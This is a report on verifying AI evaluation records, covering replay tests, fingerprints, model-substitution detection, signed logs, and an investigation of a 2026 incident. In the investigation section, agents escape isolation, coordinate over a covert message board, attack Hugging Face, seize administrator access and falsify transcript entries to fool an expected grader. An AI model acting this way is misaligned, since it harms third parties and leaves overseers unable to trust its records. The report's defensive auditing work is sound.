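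The refusal test suits this method in that it has 50 answers to each prompt. But refusals are short and formulaic, and different models may word them almost identically. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) notes that models with similar designs or training can behave so similarly that tests based only on their output are not very robust.

*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) compares the suspect answer to each prompt with many answers, typically 100, that the auditor generates with a trusted copy of the model. The auditor ranks the suspect answer among them by the probability the trusted copy assigns to each. If the same model generated the suspect answers, their ranks across prompts should be spread evenly from lowest to highest.

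### Finding a few substitutes among genuine answers

A careful forger would mix invented transcripts with real ones. *API-TAIL* (2026), from TokenRhythm Technologies, describes a test for a similar problem, in which a service secretly sends some of its customers' requests to a cheaper model.

The auditor runs each answer through the claimed model. A token's surprisal is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives it, so unlikely tokens have high surprisal. The test compares the answer's total surprisal with the total the model would expect for its own writing:

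z = (actual surprisal − expected surprisal) / standard deviation

If the model expects a total of 40 with a standard deviation of 5, and the answer's total is 58, then z is 3.6.

Honest services use different settings, which tend to raise or lower the surprisal of all the answers together. One such setting is temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses tokens. The test finds the temperature at which the scores average about zero, then counts the answers that still score above 3. It flags the service if there are more of these than honest settings normally produce.

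The test raised a false alarm at most 6.9% of the time on 26 services believed to be honest. The table shows how often it detected that another model had written 10% of 200 answers supposedly from Qwen3.8-27B, an openly released model.

| Substitute | Answers of up to 30 tokens | Answers of up to 400 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Previous release, served by another company | 33% | 69% |
| Previous release, served by its developer | 42% | 0% |
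| Related model with a different design | 73% | 100% |
| Smaller related model | 83% | 99% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, from another developer | 100% | 100% |

The 0% is a serious weakness. The test detected the previous release fairly easily when another company served it, but not in longer answers when its own developer served it. Even when the previous release produced 25% of those answers, the test detected it only 7% of the time.

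In the same study, adapted versions of the two earlier tests never detected the substitution when 10% of either model's output was replaced with output from the main substitute. The new test's creators made this comparison, so it needs independent confirmation.

A test like this would probably detect the 1,600 invented refusals if another company's model had written them. A forger can avoid this detection by having the named model write them.

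### Tests that need a live system

Several newer tests send specially chosen questions to a running system. *KBF* (2026) uses questions at the limit of a model's knowledge. It detected all 155 substitutions in its trial and raised no false alarms in 16 comparisons of a model with itself. With so few comparisons, though, a test that wrongly flagged 10% of honest services would still have about a 19% chance of raising no false alarms.

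*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) asks the system to generate random output, and uses a small pilot to estimate how many questions the full test will need. *AgentProv* (2026), which is designed for agents, repeatedly offers a system a choice of tools, records how often it picks each one, and adds up the squared differences from the reference model's frequencies. If the reference picks three tools 50%, 30% and 20% of the time and the suspect picks them 30%, 50% and 20%, the sum is 0.04 + 0.04 + 0 = 0.08.

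These tests show which model the developer is running now, but they can't settle which model produced older transcripts, because the auditor can't go back and choose the questions. A result may also go out of date quickly, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends continuous automated monitoring of how a company's models respond.

### Did it come from the claimed run?

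Suppose the developer gives its model a hidden instruction to refuse anything dangerous, runs the 40 prompts and deletes the instruction from the transcripts. The named model wrote every refusal, so the transcripts may pass identity tests. But they are false, because they omit part of the prompt the model was answering.

To catch this, the auditor can give the model the recorded prompt and see whether it produces the recorded answer. This may seem impossible with a system that answers differently each time, but the randomness comes from a number called a seed. In a common method, the model gives each possible token *i* a score ℓᵢ. The software uses the seed to generate a noise value *g*ᵢ, multiplies it by the temperature *T*, and picks the token with the highest total:

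zᵢ = ℓᵢ + T × gᵢ

The same model, prompt, settings and seed should therefore always give the same answer.

Even with its randomness turned off, a model often gives different answers to the same prompt, because computers round numbers as they add them. A machine that keeps three significant digits would calculate (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 as 100, but 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) as 101. The order of the additions inside a model depends on the type of chip, the software and how many other requests are in the same batch. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which one model, with its randomness turned off, answered the same prompt 1,000 times and gave 80 different answers.

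*MarginGate* (2026) found that such changes are rare and happen when two tokens are nearly tied. But each new token depends on the ones before it, so one changed token can change the rest of an answer.

Newer software can prevent this. According to *LLM-42* (2026), two popular systems for running models, vLLM and SGLang, have recently adopted methods that make output repeatable. *Vosti* (2026) uses machine-checked proofs to show that its scores stay identical to the last bit for a fixed model and setup. An auditor could then rerun the prompt and look for an exact match. This would help only if the developer had used such software for the original run and could recreate the setup.

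### Checking one token at a time

For ordinary logs, Karvonen and colleagues feed the whole recorded answer into the model and check, at each position, which token the model would have picked after the recorded text so far. Because each check uses the recorded text, one early difference can't disrupt everything after it. This is also faster than generating a new answer, because the model can process all the positions at once.

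Their method, Token-DiFR, measures how far the recorded token falls short of the winner. In this invented example, the temperature is 1.

| Possible token | Model's score | Noise from the seed | Total | Distance from winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cannot | 5.00 | 0.20 | 5.20 | 0 |
| won't | 4.80 | 0.39 | 5.19 | 0.01 |
| can | 3.10 | −0.60 | 2.50 | 2.70 |

Rounding could easily explain "won't" in the transcript, but it almost certainly can't explain "can". If the transcript has "can", the auditor should suspect a different model, prompt, setting or seed.

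In tests on three models with 8 to 30 billion parameters, over 98% of the tokens from honest runs matched. Token-DiFR detected 4-bit quantization almost perfectly from 300 tokens, and a wrong seed from 100 to 500 tokens on two of the models. Someone who invents an answer without using the seed should be at least as easy to catch as someone who uses the wrong seed. A single 30-token refusal might be too short to judge, but ten or twenty refusals together should be enough.

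Smaller changes were harder to detect. When Karvonen and colleagues allowed for several types of hardware, the basic version of the test could not reliably distinguish a temperature of 1.1 from 1.0 on one model. For the same model, using a different but legitimate software package caused discrepancies about as large as those from a compressed memory cache, a fault the test was meant to detect. Auditors would therefore need to calibrate the test on genuine runs from the developer's own system.

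Bugs can also make genuine transcripts fail verification. Anthropic disclosed in 2025 that a fault in its service had kept the model from choosing its most likely tokens and had gone undetected for weeks. A correct copy of the model would not reproduce transcripts from those weeks, even though nobody had falsified them.

Passing the test also shows only that the model can produce the transcripts. If a model refuses one request in four, its developer could try seeds until the model refuses, about four per request on average, and submit only the refusals, which would all replay perfectly. The auditor can prevent this by setting the seeds in advance or requiring a simple rule, such as using the run number as the seed. Replay also can't show when a run took place, so a developer could generate transcripts the night before the audit and date them last March, though they would still be real model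 output.

### Fingerprints saved during the run

Another approach is to save some of the model's internal calculations while it runs, since saving all of them would take far too much space. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) saves the 128 largest values from the model's last layer once every 32 tokens and compresses them into a 258-byte fingerprint. It uses the largest values because rounding affects them least. The auditor later feeds the same text through the model and compares the new values with the saved ones.

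The table shows how many of the 128 values had a different exponent, the part of a stored number that gives its rough size.

| What changed between the run and the check | Values that differed, out of 128 |
|---|---|
| Type or number of chips | At most 20 |
| Software for one part of the calculation | At most 28 |
| A hidden instruction in the prompt | At least 67 |
| The model | At least 125 |

Ong and colleagues rejected a run if more than 38 values differed, and they neither rejected a genuine run nor accepted a false one. They chose the limits after studying the errors in some of the same experiments, so the method might not do as well on a new system. Still, the gap between genuine and false runs was wide. The method also caught hidden instructions, including a short one telling the model to praise tacos, which is promising for the refusal test. It is less reliable at detecting slight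 changes to a model or prompt.

Activation-DiFR, a similar method from Karvonen and colleagues, detected 4-bit quantization from two tokens. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes a real training project in which strangers' computers generated text and the organisers used TOPLOC to check random batches, without saying in advance which ones.

That project faced a different threat from the one an auditor faces. The strangers might have wanted to save money by using a smaller model, but they would have had to run the full model anyway to produce the right fingerprint. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), which studies a related method, reports that all attempts to construct convincing fake internal values failed. But a developer falsifying a safety test already has the right model and doesn't mind running it. As Karvonen and colleagues point out, it could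 write any text it likes, feed the text through the model and save a perfect fingerprint. Showing that the model generated the text requires a check that uses the seed, because the fingerprint shows only that the model processed it.

### What access the tests need

| Test | What the auditor needs |
|---|---|
| Text detector | The text, preferably many samples from one source |
| Watermark | The text and the key |
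| Comparison of two sets of answers | Several answers per prompt, and the named model with the same settings |
| Rank or surprisal test | The answers and the named model's weights |
| Specially chosen questions | A running system and a trusted reference |
| Token-DiFR | Weights, full prompts, settings, sampling software and seeds |
| TOPLOC or Activation-DiFR | Weights, full prompts, the text and fingerprints saved during the run |

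Token-DiFR doesn't need the seed if the developer ran the test at temperature zero, because the model always picks the highest-scoring token. If the seeds are missing, an auditor can check how probable the recorded tokens are on average. Karvonen and colleagues found that this check needs roughly five to ten times as much text to detect some faults, and that a dishonest developer can defeat it by adjusting the temperature.

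Most of the stronger tests need the model's weights. Leading developers guard these closely, and auditors would get them in full only at AAL-3 and above. The check could instead run on the developer's machines while the auditor watches, but the auditor would need evidence that those machines hold the right model. Hardware attestation might provide that evidence.

In principle, a cryptographic proof could show that an answer came from a particular model without revealing the model's weights. Ong and colleagues estimate that one such method would take about 23 days to produce a proof for a single 2,000-token answer from a 13-billion-parameter model, and 18 days to check the proof.

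### Datasets invented by language models

Many records contain no model output to replay. In 2023, Taloni, Scorcia and Giannaccare reported in *JAMA Ophthalmology* that they had asked GPT-4, connected to a tool for running code, to invent a clinical trial comparing two kinds of cornea transplant. They told it which operation should do better. It produced a table of patients that favored that operation, although real trials had found the two about equally effective.

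The journal *Nature* asked the biostatistician Jack Wilkinson, who later worked on INSPECT-SR, and his colleague Zewen Lu to examine the table. They found that many patients' names didn't match their recorded sex and that too many ages ended in 7 or 8. Measurements before and after surgery were also unrelated, although a patient's eyesight before an operation normally gives some indication of the result. Common sense is enough to spot the mismatched names, while digit and correlation tests look for signs like the other two.

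A forger can learn from such mistakes. In a 2025 follow-up, Taloni and other colleagues had a newer model invent several datasets and searched them for signs of fabrication, such as clinic visits at weekends. They then told the model to avoid those signs. The new datasets had far fewer, and some passed all the checks.

Survey answers have the same problem. *The potential existential threat of large language models to online survey research* (Westwood, 2025) describes an AI agent that answered questionnaires in the role of an invented person. The agent passed nearly all the standard questions meant to catch inattentive people and bots.

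Nobody appears to have run a similar experiment with invented AI evaluation logs. The medical examples suggest that a first attempt at inventing them would contain contradictions between columns, such as a job running on a machine that was offline for maintenance. A developer could remove these by writing a program that simulates the whole system. The replay methods don't work on a table of scores alone, because it contains no text to run through the model. The auditor should ask for the transcripts behind the scores, along with the seeds and settings.

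## How METR and Redwood checked OpenAI's records in 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI then let two METR staff members and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, examine its records of what the agents had done. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what the three found and how they tested the records.

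This is probably the most detailed public example of outsiders checking an AI developer's real records. It can't show how often the checks catch false records, because nobody knows how many of the records were false or missing.

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability, and OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages through Artifactory, a shared service that supplied them with software packages. About 700 of those joined the attack. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and about 5% of GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

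The investigators' two main sources, a copy of the agents' message board and a set of the agents' transcripts, both came from OpenAI.

### Three visits

The investigators planned to spend two days at OpenAI and ended up spending six, over three visits.

| Visit | Transcripts | Message board | Share of the agents' activity in the transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80, then about 200 more | About 150,000 entries, then all 1.2 million late on the last day | Unknown |
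| 5–6 August | About 285 | 1.2 million entries | About 30%, by OpenAI's later estimate |
| 15–16 August | About 1,300 | 1.2 million entries | A little over 90% |

METR and Redwood had no direct access to OpenAI's infrastructure. They could ask for data, but OpenAI decided whether to collect it. Several times, it did collect what they asked for. They also spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth.

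They could not run the research model either. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model, and that its own researchers could not use it. They therefore could not replay the transcripts, at least for the roughly 95% of agents that used this model.

OpenAI had chosen the first 285 or so transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face's internal systems. This kind of search finds the most obvious attackers but can miss agents that helped in other ways. On 3 August the investigators proposed a broader set of data, but said they could continue with what they had if their report described its limits. OpenAI chose to continue with the existing data because collecting the additional data would have taken much longer.

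The investigators then took 100 random messages from the board and looked for the agents that had written them. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and the investigators found in the transcripts which agent wrote only three of them. OpenAI searched more thoroughly and found six. Six out of 15 is compatible with a true share anywhere from 16% to 68%, so OpenAI repeated the test with about 300 messages that were clearly about the attack and traced 25% of them. It estimated that the true share was roughly 30%, since its search would have missed some authors.

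The first set of transcripts was missing most of the activity it was supposed to document. The test checked traces on the board against the transcripts. Checking in this direction, from source to record, can reveal omissions, and here it did because the board contained traces of agents whose transcripts OpenAI had not supplied. OpenAI confirmed the problem with a larger test of its own and then provided the missing data, which is some evidence of good faith.

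For the third visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts that it had found by searching the ExploitGym runs of 7–13 July for the name of the message board. Of these, 1,074 came from runs of the research model and 122 from runs of GPT-5.6 Sol. Together with the earlier set, which partly overlapped with this one, there were about 1,300 transcripts.

An outsider can work out what a search might miss more easily when it follows a simple rule than when a company picks files by several signs of intrusion. But OpenAI still ran the search, and the investigators could not run it themselves because they had no access to its systems. They needed another test of how complete the new set was.

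### Tracing 100 messages

The investigators again drew 100 random messages from the board, leaving out shared files. They told an AI agent to search exhaustively for the exact action that had written each message, and to try other methods if the first search failed.

| Result | Messages |
|---|---|
| Found the agent and the action that wrote the message | 93 |
| Found the likely agent, but its transcript ended before the message | 3 |
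| Found the agent, but a reset had erased that period of activity | 2 |
| Found the likely agent, but not the action, for unknown reasons | 1 |
| Found an agent that had probably written a script that sent the message | 1 |
| Found no agent | 1 |

These rows add up to 101, although the sample had 100 messages. According to the main text, the search found the agent but not the action for six messages, but the table lists seven, so one of the rows is probably wrong. The web version of the investigation from Redwood Research corrects a mislabelled line in one chart but has the same table.

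The investigators concluded that they had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. A sample of 100 leaves some uncertainty about this figure. Let *p* be the share of all messages that this search would have traced to an action. The lower end of an exact 95% interval is the value of *p* at which 93 or more successes would occur only 2.5% of the time:

P(at least 93 out of 100, given *p*) = 0.025

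The upper end is the value at which a count of 93 or fewer would occur 2.5% of the time. The interval runs from 86% to 97%. If there were really 101 messages, the interval would run from about 85% to 97%, so the error in the table hardly matters.

The investigators also concluded that the agents in their transcripts were responsible for "well over 95%" of the relevant messages, because they found a probable author for 99 of the 100 messages they sampled. The 95% confidence interval for that result is 94.6% to almost 100%, so the claim is plausible but slightly stronger than the sample alone can support.

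Most of the gaps seem to have ordinary causes, such as resets, which returned an agent's working environment to an earlier state and erased its recent activity from the transcript. The investigators first calculated that resets had erased 7.5% of the agents' activity after finding the board. They thought this figure was too high, and a separate method gave an estimate of 3–4%. OpenAI redacted their reasons for doubting the first figure, so readers can't check the lower one.

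The intervals account only for random sampling error. An agent that read the board but never posted couldn't appear in the sample, however active it was in the attack, and neither could messages deleted from the board. If OpenAI had withheld an agent's transcript and removed its messages, tracing would not have revealed the gap.

Withholding only the transcripts would have been easier to detect. If the missing agents had written 1% of the messages, a sample of 100 would have had a 63% chance of including at least one of theirs, by the sampling formula for traced records. The one message without an identified author could have come from a missing agent, but it is at least as likely that the search failed. In the second visit's test, the first search missed half of the authors OpenAI later found.

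### The entries left out of the message data

The copy of the board came from a part of Artifactory that held about 20 million files and folders. The investigators worked with only the 1,200,597 entries that began with "zz", a prefix the agents used to mark their messages. These were 1,048,169 pieces of 5,855 files, 70,677 messages and automated logs, and 81,751 entries that the investigators couldn't categorise. They thought most of the uncategorised entries were pieces of files and perhaps a few thousand were messages.

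This left about 18.8 million entries. The investigators examined them with help from an OpenAI researcher, and the entries didn't look like deliberate communication. In a random sample selected by GPT-5.6 Sol, over 90% were related to cheating on hacking tests, such as attempts to reach web addresses connected with the tests.

A sample can easily miss rare entries. Suppose the 18.8 million entries contained another 70,000 messages, about as many as the investigators had already found. Those messages would be less than 0.4% of the total, so the investigators would need to check about 800 random entries for a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

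The agents also communicated in other places, including other parts of Artifactory and outside services. OpenAI estimated that the main board held at least 95% of the unauthorised messages sent through Artifactory. The investigators thought this estimate was consistent with what they knew, but did not check it carefully. Their scans of the transcripts suggested that outside services carried a small minority of the relevant messages.

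### Rebuilding the timestamps

The transcripts gave approximate start and end times for each run but no timestamps for individual actions. The investigators needed these timestamps to put events in order and to match messages with the agents that wrote and read them. OpenAI said it couldn't reconstruct the timestamps with the time and computing power available.

They looked for moments when an agent had learned the real time, such as when it asked its computer for the date or received a dated reply from a web server. They then estimated the times in between by counting steps in the transcript. If an agent saw the time *t*₁ at step *k*₁ and *t*₂ at step *k*₂, the estimated time of step *k* is

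t = t₁ + (t₂ − t₁) × (k − k₁) / (k₂ − k₁)

For example, if step 100 took place at 14:00 and step 160 at 14:30, the method estimates that step 120 took place at 14:10. The method assumes that every step takes equally long, so one slow action can make the estimates around it inaccurate.

To test the method, the investigators hid a known time, estimated it from the others and compared the two. In about 139,000 such tests, the median error was about 12 seconds, and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes. The worst was about nine hours off. Known times tend to cluster, so the test mostly measured accuracy where other known times were close by. The investigators warn that estimates near the start or end of a transcript may be hours off.

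This was a consistency check. The investigators also chose 20 actions and asked OpenAI for the exact times, which they compared with their own estimates. For the ten actions where the agent had learned the time, the estimates were accurate to within a few seconds. For the other ten, which fell between actions of that kind, they were accurate to within a few minutes.

If a quarter of all the in-between estimates were badly wrong, a random sample of only ten would still include no bad ones about 6% of the time. Together, the two tests are good evidence that most of the times are roughly right, but weaker evidence that the transcripts are authentic, because OpenAI supplied both the transcripts and the 20 exact times.

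Discrepancies can be hard to interpret. For example, one agent appeared to have falsified an entry in its transcript before the message board existed, much earlier than any other agent. The investigators thought that either the transcript was out of order, the estimated time was wrong, or the entry wasn't false.

Many transcripts also ended at the same moment, early on 12 July, including a large share of two batches that had started at different times. The investigators don't know why. Messages about the attack became much rarer at around that time, which suggests that most of the agents really had stopped and their transcripts hadn't been cut short.

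### Looking for redaction

OpenAI's staff attested that the transcripts were unredacted, and the investigators noticed no sign of redaction. However, the transcripts already had gaps from resets and early endings, so a cleanly removed passage could be hard to recognise.

OpenAI redacted the published report. The investigators' private version had over 100 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. OpenAI let them publish 30, so they paraphrased some of the others. OpenAI also removed some technical details and quantities. The investigators say that, except where the report notes otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions. Readers have to trust the investigators on this, much as the investigators had to trust OpenAI about the transcripts.

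METR took no payment for the work, although OpenAI provided about $400,000 worth of free access to its models for the analysis. The investigators say they worried about discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders in after an incident, and that this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, but they stand by their conclusions.

### False entries made by the agents

The investigators found clear evidence that agents had falsified tool-call entries in at least 96 of their own transcripts, or just over 7% of the set. The true number is probably higher, because the search missed several cases the investigators knew about.

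The agents apparently did this to fool an automated grader. They believed it would read their transcripts to check how they had solved the task, but OpenAI had not set up such a check. At least 20% of the agents in the dataset showed a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts.

Such entries could deceive OpenAI's staff as well as an auditor. Replay tests can verify model output, but they would probably not help here because they don't check what happened on the computer the model was using.

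All the false entries that the investigators found were small, obvious tests. They looked for subtler or more extensive falsification and found none, and they found no agent that had managed to change earlier entries. They acknowledge that a very successful falsification might be impossible to detect from the transcript. But they argue that well-hidden tampering is much more advanced than the crude tests they saw, and that they would expect to have seen something in between if agents had got that far.

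This argument is reasonable but limited. The agents shared their work on the board, so if one had made an advance, the others would probably have exchanged messages about it. The investigators saw no such messages, but they didn't search thoroughly.

### A copy made after agents became administrators

OpenAI said it copied the message board on 20 July. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, agents had obtained a key to Artifactory's administrator account on 13 July, and agents using a different unreleased model regained administrator access on 19 July. Anyone with administrator access could probably have changed or deleted messages before OpenAI copied them.

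The investigators think it unlikely that agents altered the board significantly. They saw agents try to delete or edit messages but never saw one succeed, and the agents had little reason to do it. However, the investigators' transcripts end on 13 July, and agents that failed to delete messages without administrator rights might have succeeded with them. The lack of a motive is therefore a better argument than the failed attempts, and the investigators say they can't rule out changes.

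If agents did delete messages, this could also have affected the tracing test. The investigators drew their 100 messages from the copy of 20 July, so they could not have selected a deleted message, and the 86–97% interval describes only the messages that remained.

### Using a suspect to analyse the evidence

The transcripts were often millions of tokens long, so three people could not read them all in six days. They relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. These agents traced the messages, helped rebuild the timestamps and searched every transcript for 12 kinds of behaviour. The agents produced well over 1,000 pages of analysis, and the investigators had little time to read the results of three of the 12 searches.

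The agents made mistakes. One left out a large amount of data when drawing an early chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. An early search for deception missed the falsified tool-call entries. The investigators found these only during the third visit, when they followed up the earlier results and then ran a separate search for tampering.

GPT-5.6 Sol also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face with a harmless-sounding description, and GPT-5.6 Sol's analysis did not make clear that this was deceptive. The investigators never noticed GPT-5.6 Sol lying, but they admit that they might have missed it, and that reading about agents working together could have encouraged the model to protect those agents.

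This doesn't affect all the checks equally. When an analysis agent claims to have found the action that wrote a message, a person can check by opening the transcript at that point. A claim that there was nothing to find is much harder to check. The 93 successful traces are therefore better evidence than the finding of no subtle falsification, which depends on GPT-5.6 Sol having read over a thousand transcripts properly. An auditor could reduce this problem by having another company's model repeat the searches.

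### How well AI models investigate

MessageBoardAuditBench, a test based on a different incident, gives some idea of how much an AI investigator might miss. In that incident, OpenAI agents had used an obscure German wiki as a message board, and outside researchers published the wiki's logs and a report on them. In the benchmark, an AI model receives the logs without the researchers' analysis and has to write a report on what happened and why. Another model then compares this report with the summary of the researchers' report and 38 findings from it.

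Claude Opus 5 got the highest average score of the 12 models, 51.5%, although an older Claude model took over partway through some of its runs. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 29% with a 10-minute limit, 39% with 30 minutes and 49% with two hours. The scores mostly measure how much of the human report a model reproduced, so a score of 50% doesn't mean that half of the model's claims were false. The 3,000-word limit also made the models leave things out, and some covered more when they could write 5,000 words.

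OpenAI's models were less likely than the others to conclude that the agents came from an AI developer. To test whether the models were biased in favor of their own developer, the benchmark's designers replaced "OpenAI" with "Anthropic" and "GPT" with "Claude" in the logs. OpenAI's models still did worse than the others, and the designers found no statistically significant bias towards any one company. With only three runs for each model and time limit, the test could have missed a modest bias.

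The benchmark gives models a fixed set of wiki logs and doesn't require them to notice that most of the relevant transcripts are missing. In the investigation at OpenAI, the human investigators noticed the gap and needed two more visits to get the rest, which may have been the most valuable part of their work.

### Can anyone verify these logs?

Critics of the investigation argue that nobody can verify the logs. They object that OpenAI did not sign its records, that the agents could falsify some entries and that OpenAI chose what to hand over. Some agents signed their own messages on the board, but these made up only 429 of more than 70,000 messages by the end of 13 July. The critics conclude that neither OpenAI nor the investigators can prove that the transcripts are complete or unaltered, or that they show the commands that actually ran. The critics propose that a system outside the agents'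 control sign each record as it is made.

Tracing showed that the first set of transcripts was badly incomplete and that the final set was much more complete. This does not prove that the records are authentic, and the investigators do not claim that it does. But an unsigned log can still be strong evidence if it agrees with enough other records, especially records that someone else keeps.

Hugging Face had such records. OpenAI found stolen Hugging Face credentials in files that the agents had stored with an outside service, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them in response to its own security incident. It also told OpenAI that it had come across the address of OpenAI's Artifactory system and the same outside account in its investigation. Hugging Face said it cut off the attackers' access on 13 July, and Wijk and colleagues found that the agents in the transcripts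 lost access at that time.

These matches make it very unlikely that the attack was invented or that OpenAI gave the wrong dates. They show much less about what the agents told one another or why they acted, because Hugging Face could not see the agents' reasoning. Nearly all the evidence on those questions comes from OpenAI.

OpenAI says it also worked with outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to check its understanding of the incident. These advisers add some expertise, but because they work for OpenAI, they are less independent than Hugging Face, the victim of the attack.

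The checks are therefore stronger evidence that OpenAI didn't invent the records than that it didn't remove any. OpenAI would have found it very difficult to invent 1,300 long transcripts that matched more than 70,000 messages, and it had only a few weeks. It could have removed one embarrassing conversation from both sources far more easily, and the investigators' checks would probably not have caught the removal. There is no sign that OpenAI did this.

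### The dispute over the graders' logs

Critics also accuse OpenAI of making a false statement in its technical report. OpenAI acknowledges in the report that models sometimes tried to tamper with their outputs or logs, but says that none of the attempts it observed to manipulate tool records "affected the logs that our graders or monitors ultimately see". Yet Wijk and colleagues found false tool-call entries in at least 96 of the transcripts OpenAI gave them.

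The two statements conflict if OpenAI meant the July test and if its graders and monitors see the same transcripts that the investigators saw. Neither is certain. OpenAI's sentence appears in a passage about cheating in both training and evaluations, and doesn't say which runs it covers. The graders or monitors might instead use a separate log that the agents had not affected. In the July test, no grader read the transcripts to check how the agents had solved their tasks.

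The investigators can't settle the question, because they had not seen OpenAI's report before publication and checking its claims was outside their scope. But they thought the kind of grader the agents feared would probably have read transcripts like the ones the investigators were given. If so, it would have seen the false entries.

The critics therefore go too far in claiming that OpenAI's statement has been proved false. But the statement is at best unclear, and the investigators' finding is more specific and includes a count of the affected transcripts. An auditor shouldn't take the statement as assurance that the tool-call entries in the July transcripts are accurate. To resolve the dispute, OpenAI would need to say which logs it meant and let someone compare them with the 96 transcripts.

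## Protecting records when they are made

In 2026, OpenAI could give outside investigators only unsigned transcripts, so the investigators had to look for signs of tampering weeks after the event. A developer can make such checks much easier by sealing its records as it creates them, which lets an auditor detect any later change. The basic tools are old and inexpensive. Newer methods can provide evidence that a particular program produced a record, or that a model learned from a particular dataset, but researchers have mostly tried them on small models. None of the published experiments appears to have used records that a large AI developer supplied for an audit.

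### Hashes, signatures and timestamps

The simplest precaution is for the developer to send the auditor a hash of each transcript on the day of the run. If anyone later changes a score in the transcript, its hash will no longer match the one the auditor has. The hash doesn't reveal the text, so the developer can send it long before deciding what the auditor may read. For very short records, the developer should add some random characters before hashing. Otherwise the auditor could hash both "refused" and "complied" and see which one matches.

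A digital signature shows who approved a file. The signer has a private key, which nobody else knows, and a public key, which anybody may have. The signer's software hashes the file and uses the private key to turn the hash into a signature. Anyone with the public key can check whether the signature matches the file, but they can't make a new one. The auditor also has to be sure whose public key it is. OpenMined's *Structured Transparency Continued* explains that web browsers solve the same problem with certificate authorities, which vouch for each website's key.

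To get a trusted timestamp, the developer sends a hash of a file to an outside authority, which adds the time and signs both. This shows that the file existed by then, but not that it was new or that its contents are true. A developer could invent a transcript in January and get a genuine timestamp for it in March. It could also get timestamps for ten versions of a result and later show only the most flattering one.

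### A log of four records

In a hash chain, each record's hash is computed from both the record and the previous hash. Suppose a developer runs four prompts 50 times each and logs 48, 41, 50 and 46 refusals by its model. A real log would use a hash function such as SHA-256, but this example uses a toy function that is easy to check by hand. It adds the record to the previous hash, multiplies by 37 and keeps the last three digits. The first hash is 776, because 48 × 37 = 1,776. The second is 229, because (776 + 41) × 37 = 30,229.

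Someone later changes record 2 from 41 refusals to 45.

| Record | Refusals as logged | Hash as logged | Refusals after the change | Hash recalculated | Match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48 | 776 | 48 | 776 | Yes |
| 2 | 41 | 229 | 45 | 377 | No |
| 3 | 50 | 323 | 50 | 799 | No |
| 4 | 46 | 653 | 46 | 265 | No |

Nobody touched records 3 and 4, but their hashes no longer match because each hash depends on the one before it. An auditor who had kept only the last hash, 653, would know that something had changed. Deleting record 2, or swapping it with record 3, would also change the last hash.

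The chain gives no protection if nobody else has a copy of any of these hashes. The person who changed record 2 could replace the stored hashes with 377, 799 and 265, and the log would then contain no mismatches.

A Merkle tree lets an auditor check one record without seeing the others. The developer hashes each record, joins the hashes in pairs, and hashes each joined pair. The developer then repeats the joining and hashing until one hash, the root, is left.

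| What the hash covers | As logged | After the change to record 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Record 1 | 776 | 776 |
| Record 2 | 517 | 665 |
| Record 3 | 850 | 850 |
| Record 4 | 702 | 702 |
| Records 1 and 2 | 841 | 317 |
| Records 3 and 4 | 424 | 424 |
| All four (the root) | 805 | 417 |

Suppose the auditor has the root, 805, and wants to check record 3. The developer supplies that record and two hashes, 702 and 841. The auditor hashes the record to get 850, combines it with 702 to get 424, and combines that with 841 to get 805. For a log of 2,000 transcripts, the developer would need to supply only 11 hashes with each transcript the auditor checks. The auditor doesn't need to see the other transcripts, which is useful when most of them are private conversations with customers.

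### Who should hold the key

If a developer signs its log with its own key, management can change record 2, recalculate the hashes and sign the log again. The new signature will be valid. The key therefore has to be out of reach of the people or systems whose conduct the log records.

Where the key should be kept depends on whom the auditor suspects. Keeping it on a separate server may be enough to protect a log from an AI agent, if the agent can't get into that server. In the July 2026 incident, agents obtained administrator access to the service that stored their messages, so a key on that service would have been useless. A key held by another team protects against a single dishonest engineer. To protect against management, the key has to be held by an outside organisation or inside a chip that never releases it.

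The developer could also send the latest root to the auditor every evening, so that the protection wouldn't depend on the developer's key. A public log works similarly. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) recommends an append-only log, which can produce a short proof that it still contains all its earlier entries, so anyone who kept an old root can detect a deletion.

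Someone can still falsify a record after the event but before it is sealed. If the root goes out at midnight, they have the rest of the day to alter a transcript from that morning. More frequent roots leave less time for this, but an outside key holder will still sign a false record if it receives one.

### Checking a record without reading it

People often decide whether a document is real by looking at it. For example, a police officer checks that a driving licence has the right layout and that the photograph matches the driver. OpenMined, which develops privacy software, calls this relying on internal consistency and identifies two drawbacks. Someone can fake the appearance with enough effort. The check also exposes far more information than necessary, since the officer only needs to know whether the person may drive but also sees their address and date of birth.

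Consistency checks on AI logs share both drawbacks and may require an auditor to read thousands of transcripts. "Input verification" is OpenMined's term for confirming that hidden information is true. It is one part of structured transparency, an approach in which people share only the information needed for a particular purpose.

Signatures are one tool for input verification. For example, an outside grader could read the 2,000 transcripts in the refusal test and sign a statement that the model refused 1,980 times. The auditor could confirm who made the statement without seeing any transcripts. But a signature covers only the exact file that someone signed, so it can't show that a figure calculated from signed files is correct.

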